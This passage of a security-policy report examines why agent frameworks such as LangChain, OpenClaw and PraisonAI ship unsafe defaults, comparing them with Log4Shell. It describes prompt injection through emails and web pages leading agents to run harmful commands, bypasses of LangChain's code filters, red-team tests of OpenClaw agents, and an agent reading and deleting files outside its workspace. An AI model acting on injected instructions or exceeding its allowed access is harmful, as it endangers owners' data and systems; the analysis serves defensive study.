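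Lack of resources explains the 2013 mistake better than the default that followed. Corbet thinks any reasonable review should have caught the flaw, and the Board says the volunteers could not obtain the review they needed. In The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, Grobmeier said a better-funded team would not necessarily have found the vulnerability. But in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, he said the company's security course might have prevented Log4Shell had it existed earlier. GitHub has an interest in that answer, but the answer fits the Board's view that the missing resource was expertise.

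After LOG4J2-905, turning lookups off would have taken little extra programming, because the team was writing the switch anyway. In the model of the maintainer's decision, *W* was small, and the likely loss of users, *L*, was probably small too. The maintainers kept the feature on because they expected almost no harm from it, so even a slight risk of breaking someone's program outweighed the benefit of turning it off. Once they understood the harm, they removed the feature within three weeks.

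### Old versions stay in use

A new default protects only the people who install it. According to Karwasz, half of users had downloaded a patched version within 30 days, but three years later 20% were still downloading a vulnerable one. *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, by Sonatype, which runs the main public repository of Java libraries, reports that roughly 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 were vulnerable. *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the share had fallen to 10.3%, or 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads in Sonatype's latest count, compared with nearly 12% over the whole year.

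Download counts are an imperfect measure of exposure. They include repeat downloads by automated systems, which fetch the same old version each time they rebuild a program, and they miss machines that nobody has touched since 2021. But the old versions are still causing harm. In October 2026, *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) described a break-in through the five-year-old flaw at servers holding 6.8 million documents, though there was no sign so far that the intruder had copied them in bulk.

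Vulnerable copies of Log4j have stayed in use partly because many organisations did not know they had it. Programmers build libraries into other libraries, so a company may buy a finished product with Log4j several layers down. The Board called the vulnerability "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Maintainers who postpone a safer default therefore add to the number of old installations that a later change won't reach.

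### Moving optional features into separate packages

The Log4j team had started on a more thorough remedy before the crisis. In 2018 it created a new branch, version 3, to move JNDI and every other feature that relied on optional outside components into packages of their own. The team finished the split in September 2024, a year after three developers began grant-funded work on the project. According to the Apache Log4j documentation, JNDI lookups in version 3 require a separate package, log4j-jndi.

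A separate package is safer than an off switch because the risky code is absent unless somebody adds it. In some programs, attackers could still reach lookups after users had switched them off. People who need JNDI have to add one package when they upgrade, so the extra work falls mainly on them. Maintainers can also gauge demand for each package from its download count. Log4j's maintainers now remove packages that few people download, and they accept a new one only if it has a proven user base and somebody to maintain it.

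The six years that the split took are better evidence for the resources explanation than the default is. Volunteers can change one default quickly, but reorganising a large library while keeping the old version running takes them a long time.

The team has also changed its plan for emergencies. Karwasz says that maintainers would propose, on the first day, a fallback patch that removes the vulnerable function. If they could not agree on something better by the fifth or sixth day, they would accept the fallback. He expects this and other improvements to cut the time from report to release from 15 days to seven. An update might then remove a function that someone depends on, which the team had spent years avoiding.

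### How far the comparison with agents goes

Like Log4j with its lookups, some agent frameworks turn on features by default that few users need or even know about. Most users would lose nothing if the framework moved such a feature into a separate package. Log4Shell and prompt injection attacks also both start with a stranger's text that software treats as instructions.

Log4j's maintainers could fix this by making the library treat messages as plain text, and it still worked well for logging. A language model has no equivalent setting. Agent framework maintainers also can't remove the ability to run commands, as Log4j's maintainers removed lookups, because running commands is the framework's advertised purpose. They can restrict that ability with a sandbox or an approval prompt, but users will notice the restriction on the first day.

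Compatibility is therefore likely to be a stronger objection to stricter defaults in agent frameworks than it was in Log4j, because many users' setups depend on the access those defaults would limit. Agent framework developers also have less excuse for not knowing the risk. Log4j's maintainers did not realise that a log message could run code, but anyone who connects a language model to a shell knows that it can run commands.

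## LangChain: moving code execution behind an explicit opt-in

Some LangChain components were designed to run code written by a language model, so the maintainers knew about this behavior from the start. When people began reporting CVEs in these components, the maintainers moved them into a separate package and tried to filter the code. In June 2024 they changed the components so that they would not start unless a developer set a parameter called allow_dangerous_code. Over the same period LangChain grew from a side project into a company with investors and business customers, so its history gives some evidence on whether money affects a project's defaults.

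### Python written by a model

LangChain is a library that developers use to build applications, such as a chatbot for a company's website. The people who use the chatbot usually don't know it was built with LangChain.

In 2023, language models often got arithmetic wrong. A LangChain component called LLMMathChain worked around this by asking the model for Python code instead of an answer. If a user asked what $3,482 would grow to in six years at 4.5% interest, the model might write `3482 * 1.045**6`, and the component would run that line and return the result. PALChain did the same for longer word problems. Other components ran Python in the background to answer plain-English questions about a table of data.

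LangChain's main attraction was connecting models to other software. Its post *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark*, published about six months after the first release, lists more than 15 tools for models and seven toolkits for particular tasks, mostly written by outside contributors. By then the project had 20,000 stars, more than 400 open issues and 100 contributions waiting for review.

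LangChain's maths component, LLMMathChain, used Python's exec() function, which runs any code it receives. Instead of a sum, a user could type instructions that led the model to write a program to read the server's passwords. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), added to GitLab's vulnerability database on 5 April, describes this attack. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) recorded that attackers could also run code through PALChain. If the application ran on a company's server, such attacks would harm the company and its other users.

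### A package for the risky components

On 31 July 2023, LangChain (2023) announced in "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental" that it had moved every component with a CVE into a new package. It wanted the main library to be "more robust and production ready" and expected the separation to let it accept experimental features faster.

As with Log4j's later split, developers who installed only the main package no longer received the risky code, which was an improvement for anyone who had never wanted it. But developers who did want PALChain could still install the second package, and the move did not limit what the model's Python code could do. The second package's name was also a poor warning. "Experimental" suggests software that may break or change, and a developer could easily accept that without realising that a stranger might take over the server.

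The "experimental" label also affected how LangChain treated vulnerability reports. Its 2024 security policy excluded langchain_experimental from the bug bounty, which pays people for finding vulnerabilities. LangChain said it would mark reports about the package as "interesting or waste of time" and publish them without payment. Researchers therefore had less reason to examine the code most likely to cause harm.

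### Filters that attackers could get around

The maintainers also tried to make PALChain safer by inspecting the model's Python before running it and rejecting forbidden operations. This did not remove the danger, because Python usually offers several ways to do the same thing, and a list of forbidden operations has to cover all of them.

After the maintainers fixed one flaw in langchain_experimental, CVE-2023-44467, someone found several ways around the fix, which were recorded as CVE-2024-27444. Version 0.0.52 of the package closed those. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the bypass 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, describes several incomplete attempts to solve the problem within langchain_experimental.

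A sandbox avoids this contest because it limits what the code can reach, whatever the code looks like. In the June 2024 change that introduced the opt-in, the maintainers warned that PALChain's filters would not stop sophisticated attackers and were no replacement for a proper sandbox, which they left developers to provide.

### A vulnerability with no bug

The first of these opt-ins was for tools that send web requests. In March 2024, Yurtsev's *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* added a parameter called allow_dangerous_requests. Yurtsev noted that the documentation already described the tools as dangerous and that it was "not clear" whether an opt-in was necessary.

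Three months later the same maintainer, Yurtsev, applied the idea to code in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, which changed PALChain and several agents that answer questions about tables. Each now stops with an error unless the developer writes `allow_dangerous_code=True`. Yurtsev wanted to make it obvious that these agents relied on Python, which was not clear from their names. A developer who called `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, named after pandas, a popular Python tool for handling tables, might well have expected it only to read the table.

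The missing opt-in received its own CVE number, CVE-2024-38459. OSV's *GHSA-wmvm-9vqv-5qpp* (2024), published on 16 June, states that before version 0.0.61 the package gave access to Python "without an opt-in step". The entry classifies this as incorrect default permissions, with a severity of 7.8.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024) links to Yurtsev's change as the fix for the vulnerability, which OSV attributes to an incomplete fix for the earlier filter bypass. The change added a parameter and an error message, but once a developer sets the parameter, the agent has the same access to Python as before.

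Reports about other frameworks now mention missing opt-ins too. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55615* (2026) recorded that the agent framework Langroid passed database commands written by a model straight to the database, and listed the lack of any opt-in gate among the faults. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2576* contrasts this with a similar Langroid component that has an opt-in, off by default. The Langroid report also lists the lack of any check on the commands as a fault, so it doesn't show that an opt-in alone would have been enough.

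### What the flag does for people who never see it

The flag protects an application's users only if it changes what the developer does. A developer who sees the error may learn for the first time that the agent runs Python, and then add a sandbox or choose another tool. But the error message also gives the exact setting that removes it, and LangChain does not check whether a sandbox exists, so a developer in a hurry can add the setting in a few seconds without adding a sandbox.

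PALChain does not work at all with `allow_dangerous_code` off, whereas an agent with an ordinary safe default, such as a sandbox, can still do most of its work. The developer must therefore accept the danger or give up the component, and has usually decided to use the component before the warning appears.

The earlier hypothetical framework had 10,000 users and $50,000 of harm a year. If each user is a developer who spends five minutes reading the warning and changing the program, that time costs about $16,700 at $20 an hour. The flag would have to prevent roughly a third of the harm to repay that cost in the first year. That seems possible if many developers did not know that their programs could run Python, but optimistic if most of them did.

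The flag is more reliably useful to the maintainers. The CVE rules generally excuse documented changes from a default, so if a developer sets the flag and the application is attacked, the developer is likely to be responsible. LangChain's current documentation for *allow_dangerous_requests* states this purpose openly, calling the setting a "forced user opt-in to acknowledge" that a component can make dangerous requests. The "user" here is the developer, not the person typing into the chatbot.

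### Money, CVEs or customers?

LangChain has raised $460 million in total (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). Its main commercial product is LangSmith, a platform for testing, monitoring and running agents. Its early customers included Rakuten, Elastic and Moody's (Gola, 2024, *Announcing the General Availability of LangSmith and Our Series A*). LangChain's next round after its Series A, reported in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*), came well after the opt-in.

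| Date | Vulnerabilities and defaults | Money and customers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | First CVE, for LLMMathChain | $10 million seed round |
| July 2023 | CVE for PALChain; risky components move to a separate package | LangSmith opens to selected users |
| February 2024 | | $25 million round; LangSmith opens to everyone |
| March 2024 | Opt-in for web requests | |
| June 2024 | Opt-in for running code; CVE for its absence | |
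| October 2025 | | $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion |
| December 2025 | Automatic loading of secrets turned off by default | |
| November 2026 | | $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion |

Funding is the weakest of the three explanations. The opt-in arrived 14 months after the seed round and consisted of a parameter, a check and some warnings, which a volunteer could have written in a day or so. Funding would have mattered much more for building a sandbox, which LangChain left to developers. Funding may still have helped indirectly by giving maintainers time to deal with security reports.

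There is much more direct evidence that CVEs influenced LangChain's changes. LangChain put them in the headline of its 2023 announcement and used them to decide which components to move. The CVE for the missing opt-in probably did not prompt the June 2024 change, since it already listed the version containing the fix. But it came at the end of a series of CVEs for vulnerabilities that the filters had failed to prevent.

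A later LangChain vulnerability also involved an unsafe default. A function that rebuilds saved objects from text could fill in passwords and keys from the computer's settings, so an attacker who controlled the text could obtain them. The fix described in LangChain's December 2025 advisory, *GHSA-c67j-w6g6-q2cm*, turned this automatic loading off by default and restricted which objects the function would rebuild, although both changes could break existing programs. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564*, LangChain was still warning developers in 2026 to expect changes as it narrowed unsafe defaults in the same function.

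The CVEs may have mattered so much to LangChain because of its customers. LangSmith's closed trial began in the same month as the move to langchain_experimental, and "production ready" is a promise aimed at businesses. In its 2024 warnings, LangChain told developers to consult their security team before using the agents, and few hobbyists have one. Companies commonly scan the libraries they use for known vulnerabilities, so a CVE in the main package could have cost LangChain sales. But this is an inference from timing and wording. LangChain did not say any customer had asked for the changes, and LangSmith also works with other frameworks.

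In the model of the maintainer's decision, CVEs and business customers both raise *s*, the maintainer's share of the harm. The flag also had unusually small downsides for the maintainer. It took little work, *W*, and probably drove away few users, *L*, because users could restore the old behaviour with one setting. LangChain's history is therefore good evidence that outside pressure can produce an opt-in with such small downsides, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a protection that takes a lot of work or drives away many users.

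### LangChain's defaults in 2026

LangChain's ready-made agent package, Deep Agents, can work with files, run commands and delegate tasks to other agents. LangChain describes its approach as "trust the LLM", meaning that the agent can do anything its tools allow, and developers should set limits through the tools or a sandbox. LangChain's *Security policy* likewise advises developers to assume that a model may use its access in any way its permissions allow, so a model that can delete data from a database might do so.

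The package nevertheless gives the agent little access by default. LangChain keeps the agent's files in a temporary store for one conversation and provides no shell. Most of the protections that would matter once an agent has real access are also off by default.

| Setting | Default | What the developer must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Unavailable | Choose a sandbox, or a local shell with no sandbox |
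| Files on the real disk | Unavailable | Choose a backend that reads and writes them |
| Keeping the agent inside one folder of the real disk | Off | Set virtual_mode=True |
| Rules on which files the agent may read or change | Everything allowed | Write rules |
| Human approval of actions | Off | List the tools that need approval |

If a developer chooses the local shell, it runs commands directly on the computer with the user's full permissions. LangChain strongly recommends human approval in this case, but the developer has to configure it separately, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*. LangChain also says that the file rules do not cover tools that developers add themselves or tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data.

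The folder setting is the easiest to misunderstand. Naming a root folder for the agent provides no security when virtual_mode is off, which is the default. LangChain states this plainly in its documentation, but the default is still unsafe for developers who don't read the warning, because they can reasonably assume that the agent will stay inside the folder they named.

LangChain's rules for vulnerability reports divide responsibility in a similar way. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2026, still excludes langchain_experimental, now as "non-production" software. As of December 2026, LangChain accepts reports through Intigriti, a vulnerability-reporting platform, about default behaviour and common configurations. It rejects reports that depend on a developer "relaxing a secure default", and counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only when an attacker uses it to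 exploit a flaw in the framework's own code.

A draft of *add threat model for deepagents monorepo* (Kennedy, 2026) placed prompt injection outside the project's responsibility, and a reviewer asked why. Kennedy replied that LangChain cannot guarantee how models behave because it does not restrict which ones developers use. Kennedy also distinguished the library from the Deep Agents command-line program, a finished product that people run themselves and that should be secure in "most cases". The draft lists human approval of shell commands as a default in that program. Applications built on the library have the same protection only if their developers add it.

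## OpenClaw: a weekend project whose sandbox stays off by default

LangChain's maintainers can leave a protection to the developer who builds an application, but OpenClaw is a finished program that people install and run themselves, so any protection its maintainers leave off stays off unless the user finds the setting. They have built a sandbox and documented it at length, but in autumn 2026 they were still shipping it switched off. This makes OpenClaw a useful test of the resources explanation, because the part of the protection that takes the most resources to build already exists.

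### From one developer to a foundation

Peter Steinberger started the project in November 2025 as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna. It was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. A post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to it in late January. By 29 January it had more than 85,000 GitHub stars, nearly all from a single week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). By 26 August GitHub showed about 388,000 stars, and other developers had made 81,000 copies of the code to modify.

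In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). He now runs a team at OpenAI called Claw Labs. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a 2026 post on OpenClaw's blog, he writes that he used to publish every release alone and now does it with an employee of the foundation. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, had 933 contributors according to ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026).

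The unsafe default is easy to explain in the first weeks, when Steinberger was trying something out on his own computer, but harder to explain in version 2.0.

### Strict about access, permissive about commands

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, holds the owner's settings, passwords and connections to messaging accounts, and passes the model's requests to tools. The table separates defaults that control who can reach the Gateway from those that control what the agent may do.

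| Date | Who or what can get in | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | | Scheduled "heartbeat" messages stop going to outside contacts unless the user opts in |
| March 2026 | The installer blocks plugins if a code scan has critical findings | |
| May 2026 | Loopback address only; login required; the owner approves unknown senders | Commands run without prompts; sandbox off; automatic review of commands available but off |
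| August 2026 (version 2.0) | Setup stops a network installation that has no login | Each session can have its own permission mode; sessions without one keep the old settings |
| September 2026 | Loopback address only; a wider address needs a working login | Commands run without prompts; sandbox off |
| October 2026 | Loopback on ordinary installations; an exposed address in container images | |
| November 2026 | | No new configuration options |

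The February and March changes appear in two release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* (2026) and *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* (2026). The March change could break working installations, so the maintainers were willing to put safety ahead of compatibility in some places.

OpenClaw's security documentation of May 2026 describes a setup process that generates a login token even if only programs on the same computer can connect. A stranger who messages the agent receives a code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that setup in version 2.0 also blocks a network installation that would leave OpenClaw accessible without a login.

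One access default in that release favours convenience. The Gateway can pair with another machine on a private network after checking its identity through SSH, a standard remote login protocol, according to the version 2.0 notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026). This check is on by default, so owners who want to approve every machine by hand have to turn it off.

The defaults for commands have changed much less. The May documentation describes running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). Version 2.0 lets people choose read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, but existing sessions with no chosen mode keep their earlier permissions. In September, OpenClaw still described the sandbox as off. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which copies the official notes up to 11 November, lists version 2026.11.3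 of 10 November as the newest stable release. The notes for that version include no change to the sandbox default.

This pattern fits the model of the maintainer's decision. Setup creates the login token automatically, so *f*, the inconvenience per user, is tiny and few people leave. A limit on commands interferes with the tasks people installed OpenClaw to do. But the pattern also fits the maintainers' explanation, which may be sincere, that strangers are dangerous and the owner is not.

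### Did early versions listen to the whole network?

Accounts differ on whether OpenClaw accepted connections from any network address in its first months. The site rekt.news, which covers cryptocurrency losses, described hundreds of copies open to the internet with no login, but did not identify the setting responsible.

According to the official documentation from May 2026 onwards, an ordinary installation listens only on loopback, but container images have a different default. A container is a packaged program that runs separately from the rest of the machine, and people often use one to put software on a rented server. It has its own loopback address, so a program that listens only there is unreachable even from the computer hosting the container. A May release note, *npm openclaw 2026.5.10-beta.5* (2026), refers to separate address defaults for containers. By October, OpenClaw's *Security*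 lists the exposed address in container images as a deliberate exception and tells users to combine it with a login.

Ordinary installations may have had the same default in January as they do now, even though some copies were exposed. An owner could have changed the address, run the Gateway in a container, or put it behind a reverse proxy, which is a server that forwards outside traffic to a program. Forwarded connections can appear to come from the same computer, and the Gateway would trust them automatically, so OpenClaw now checks for this.

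The maintainers seem to weigh convenience as well as principle. In containers, where the strict address would stop the program from working as people expect, they made the exposed address the default and relied on the login.

### One trusted user for each agent

OpenClaw's trust model assumes that each Gateway serves one person or a group whose members trust each other. Anyone the owner allows to message the agent can use all of its tools. According to the May documentation, two people who don't trust each other should run separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines.

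Under this model, owners who are asked to approve a command are mostly confirming what they have just asked for. Steinberger mocks security reports based on the argument "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution). He wanted a written policy so maintainers could separate such reports from reports of real flaws, and by 30 April they had closed 746 reports as invalid.

He also argues that extra restrictions mostly burden people who don't need them. He writes that some of the hardening removed features from ordinary users, and that most of it addressed threats in shared installations that those users would never face. The complaints GitHub reported were about tighter limits on the agent's workspace, the folder it normally works in. Steinberger told GitHub it was "a hard game to find the right balance" between convenience and a default that is safe enough.

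A third reason is to preserve operator choice. In *Safer Than YOLO*, a blog post from around May 2026 that introduced automatic review of commands, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that they were not changing the default yet, and that OpenClaw should protect people "without taking away operator choice". This is a weak argument for leaving a protection off, because owners can change the setting whatever the default is.

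The larger gap in the trust model is that it covers only the people who give the agent instructions, while prompt injection comes from text the agent reads. According to the same documentation, an agent with a single trusted user can still encounter hostile instructions in emails, web pages and attachments, and owners should assume that someone can manipulate the model. The agent in the invoice example has only one user, but it reads messages from anyone who has that user's email address.

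OpenClaw's policy on vulnerability reports leaves this risk with the owner. Maintainers usually take no action on a prompt injection unless it also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. A default installation has no sandbox or approval step, so an email that leads the agent to run a harmful command may not count as a vulnerability. Auditors confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw in 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), but fixing all of them would not prevent that attack.

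The exception for well-documented defaults in the CVE rules may apply here, because OpenClaw's documentation is detailed and several pages state plainly that the sandbox is off. The October *Security* page is less clear. It describes OpenClaw's defaults as conservative and tells readers that they are "in good shape" if they keep them. It lists container images and a few workplace chat services as exceptions, but not the sandbox. Someone who read only that page could reasonably think that OpenClaw limits what commands can do. Steinberger writes more bluntly in his own post that nothing that can run tools, hold passwords and install plugins is safe by default.

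### What the critics object to

Much of the criticism is about how much an agent can access. Krebs on Security (2026) warned in March that assistants with access to a user's computer, files and accounts blur the difference between a trusted colleague and an insider threat. The Register published a hostile article after version 2.0 came out. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of that article, names two problems: the disabled sandbox and OpenClaw's unencrypted password store.

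Another AI-written summary, ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), describes one user's test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. As with the root folder in LangChain's Deep Agents, naming a folder did not confine the agent to it. A single test with a small model is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the result is what the documentation suggests.

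The same user ran OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which checks an installation for risky settings. It reported a critical problem because the sandbox was off while a small model had web access. Small models are easier to manipulate, and OpenClaw recommends sandboxing every session that uses one. Since the audit can already detect this combination, the maintainers could turn the sandbox on in only those installations, or at least make the owner decide, without affecting owners who use stronger models.

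The most public dispute is over *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study. By Steinberger's account, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found "ugly failures". He complains that they ran OpenClaw in "sudo mode" (a phrase that normally means administrator rights), with guardrails disabled, broad shell access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. He says the researchers later added a short acknowledgement that they had disabled guardrails, but the headlines didn't change.

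His objection is partly right. Administrator rights and disabled guardrails make an agent more dangerous than a default installation, so the results can't show how often ordinary users would suffer the same failures. The researchers also let hostile people talk to the agents, against OpenClaw's instructions to owners. But the other two conditions he lists, broad shell access and no sandbox, match the defaults OpenClaw documented three months later. A fairer test would use a default installation with one owner and put the hostile instructions in an email or a web page.

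Steinberger ends his reply by advising groups and companies to turn on the sandbox and use a separate agent for each set of people who trust one another. He doesn't give individual owners this advice in the post, though they also read email from strangers.

### What public configurations show

*AgentWorm*, the study that found no sandbox in 104 public configurations, also counted two other protections. *AgentWorm* searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 and found the 104 files in 88 repositories. After duplicates and files that a program could not read were removed, 82 remained.

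| Type of file | Number | Restricts commands | Sandbox on | Login set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Docker templates | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All files, including other templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

All three files that restricted commands were templates. The backups contained settings their owners had actually run. Four in five backups had a login, but none had either of the other protections.

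*AgentWorm* interprets this as people protecting the wrong thing, and describes the owners whose backups had a login as having paid attention to security. A simpler explanation is that OpenClaw's setup creates a login token by default, at least in the May documentation, so many of those 29 owners may never have thought about it. They had the protection that setup turned on and lacked the two that it left off, much like employees who stay with their savings plan's default fund. If so, the survey is better evidence for the effect of defaults than for poor judgement by users.

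The zero in the sandbox column may be partly an error. The survey counted the setting `tools.sandbox`, but in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, from July 2026, the switch is `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` or a similar setting for a single agent. It already had that name in January. An owner who followed the documentation and turned the sandbox on could therefore appear in the survey as having no sandbox. The counts for logins and restricted commands use names that match the documentation, so the finding that none of the backups restricted commands is more reliable.

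The sample is also unusual because most people never publish their configuration, and those who worry about security have a good reason not to. A published file may also leave out a protection, since a careful owner may keep a password elsewhere, as OpenClaw recommends. That might explain why only two of the 14 active deployments had a login in their files. For the backups, *AgentWorm* calculates that the true share restricting commands could be as high as 9.7%, but that range assumes the 36 files are a random sample of users, which they aren't.

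The paper also examines 393 templates for SOUL.md, a file in which owners describe an agent's personality in ordinary language. More than half had no security instructions. The rest mostly had rules such as never writing passwords to a log. Such rules may help a little, but unlike a sandbox, they work only if the model follows them.

### The cost of approving every command

An owner who wants more control without a sandbox can set OpenClaw to ask before it runs commands. In *Safer Than YOLO*, the maintainers describe this as good for strict setups but "noisy for busy agents". *AgentWorm* cites a GitHub complaint from an operator who lost 20 to 30 minutes a day to approvals and then downgraded.

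At 25 minutes a day for 230 working days, approvals would take about 96 hours a year. If the operator's time is worth $50 an hour, that costs about $4,800.

In the model of the maintainer's decision, a safe default was worthwhile only if it cost each user less than $4.80 a year in inconvenience. The operator's approvals cost a thousand times as much, about $4,800 a year. They would be worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise cause a $5,000 loss to about 96% of users every year, and the approvals prevented every such loss. This operator was annoyed enough to complain, so 25 minutes per working day is probably well above average. But even one minute per working day would cost about $190 a year, 40 times the limit.

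Approvals can also fail in ways the owner doesn't notice. *AgentWorm* found 14 GitHub issues about faults in the approval system. In one, a user chose "Always Allow" for `whoami`, a harmless command that prints the user's name. OpenClaw permanently approved the shell that ran the command, and that shell can run any other command too.

A sandbox may not pass the same test. At $50 an hour, $4.80 pays for less than six minutes of work a year, and setting up OpenClaw's sandbox takes longer than that. With the model's starting values, a skilled owner would be right to leave both protections off.

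A sandbox is easier to justify for someone with more to lose. Suppose an agent can reach a company's accounts and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, which makes the expected loss $1,000 a year. Approvals at $4,800 would still cost almost five times what they could save. A sandbox that took four hours a year to set up and repair would cost $200, so it would break even if it prevented a fifth of the expected loss.

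Approvals take more of the owner's time as the agent does more work, because the owner has to approve every new command. A sandbox takes time mainly at setup and when it blocks something a task needs. In this example, the operator would spend as much time on approvals in ten working days as on the sandbox in a year.

An operator can also combine a sandbox with approvals. Anthropic reported that automatically allowing sandboxed commands cut approvals by 84%. With the same reduction, the operator's remaining approvals would cost about $770 a year, which would be less than the expected loss in the company example but too much for a hobbyist with little at risk.

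OpenClaw's automatic review is meant to reduce the interruptions without a sandbox. A command runs if it is on the owner's list of permitted commands. Otherwise, OpenClaw sends it, with some details about it, to a second model, which can approve it once if the risk is low. Anything doubtful goes to the owner. An attacker might also try to manipulate the second model, so OpenClaw instructs it to treat the command's text as untrusted and passes the decision to a person if that text contains instructions. Like the sandbox, this mode is off until the owner turns it on. The maintainers wrote that they might make it the default for more users if it proved useful.

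### What the sandbox breaks

OpenClaw's sandbox normally uses Docker, a program for running containers. Shell commands and file changes happen in the container, while the Gateway stays outside, so the agent can still receive and answer messages. The maintainers call the sandbox an imperfect barrier that helps "when the model does something dumb".

With the sandbox on, the invoice request from the start of this report would run into several of its default limits.

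- **Files:** The agent works in a separate folder and cannot see the owner's documents. The owner has to share each folder it needs.
- **Network:** Commands have no network access, so a script cannot download an invoice or install a missing program.
- **Passwords and keys:** Commands do not receive the keys stored in the computer's environment. The owner has to supply them separately.
- **Programs:** The standard container image leaves out Node, which many plugins need.

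The owner must also build the container image before first use. Until then, commands meant for the sandbox fail with an error instead of running directly on the computer. This is safer, but if OpenClaw turned the sandbox on by default, the agent could not run any commands for a newcomer without Docker.

These restrictions make the current sandbox a poor default for a personal assistant, but they don't justify having no sandbox by default, because the maintainers chose them and could loosen them. A looser sandbox could allow network access and share one folder of documents while still keeping the agent away from saved passwords and the keys to other machines. A thief could still send out whatever is in the shared folder, but the sandbox would protect everything else on the computer.

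OpenClaw already has a milder option, `non-main`. It sandboxes group chats and channels but not the owner's main conversation, so the owner's requests would work as before. It would protect groups, where other people can write to the agent, but would do much less against hostile email, which the agent may read in the main conversation. It also needs Docker, so it can't be the default for everyone until OpenClaw can install a sandbox by itself.

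Suppose the framework in the model has 10,000 users and a finished sandbox, and supporting the sandbox as the default takes $200 of work a year. The maintainer's share of the harm is $500, as before. If each user is worth $1 to the maintainer, turning the sandbox on by default is worthwhile only if fewer than 3% of users leave. Given the complaints about workspace limits, OpenClaw's maintainers have reason to expect that more than 3% would leave if the sandbox could not access their files.

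Money could still make the sandbox less disruptive by funding the work to package it with the installer, make it run without Docker, and design a simple way to share folders. But the need for this work doesn't show that the maintainers lacked the resources for a safer default. They had enough to build three kinds of sandbox, automatic review and a system of permission modes, and they made nearly all of it opt-in.

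Organisations with their own security staff can choose safer settings. OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, describes running persistent agents like OpenClaw with sandboxing and automatic review, and it has people who can set up those protections and fix what they break. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has to find out that the sandbox is off, then do that work alone.

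## PraisonAI and the Model Context Protocol: the same choice with few and with many resources

OpenClaw's maintainers had enough help to build a sandbox and still left it off, but we can't tell from one project what a project with more or fewer resources would have done. PraisonAI, a small agent framework, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, differ widely in resources. In 2026 outside researchers told both that their software ran things without a necessary check. PraisonAI's maintainers accepted the report and released a fix, while Anthropic replied that MCP was working as intended. If lack of resources were the main reason for unsafe defaults, we would expect Anthropic, not PraisonAI, to have released the fix.

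### A login check that let everyone in

*Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026), an entry in the security company Snyk's vulnerability database, describes PraisonAI as a "low-code" way to build teams of agents, with a focus on simplicity. PraisonAI had about 7,100 GitHub stars in May 2026, compared with roughly 388,000 for OpenClaw that August. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) links to PraisonAI's code in a personal GitHub account, MervinPraison, rather than a company's or foundation's. That suggests a small operation, though an account name is weak evidence of how many people work on the project or who pays them.

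PraisonAI's older API server lets other programs start a workflow over a network. The owner writes the workflow in advance, for instance to read the day's support emails, draft replies and post a summary to colleagues. The server checks for a login before it lists the agents or runs the workflow, but the login was switched off in the code, so the check approved every caller, according to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory. There was no setting to turn it on, so an owner who wanted a login had to edit the program. When started directly, the server also listened on every network address. The advisory classifies the problem as CWE-1188, MITRE's entry for insecure initial values.

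A stranger who found such a server could not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored the content of the message and ran the owner's workflow. The harm therefore depended on what the workflow did. At a minimum, the owner paid for each run. If one run costs 20 cents in model fees, a program that triggers the workflow every minute would cost the owner $288 a day.

PraisonAI could also generate a server for deploying agents. This server had a login setting, which was off by default. The generator's default address was loopback, but the sample configuration recommended listening on every address with no login, so copying the sample left the server more exposed than keeping the defaults.

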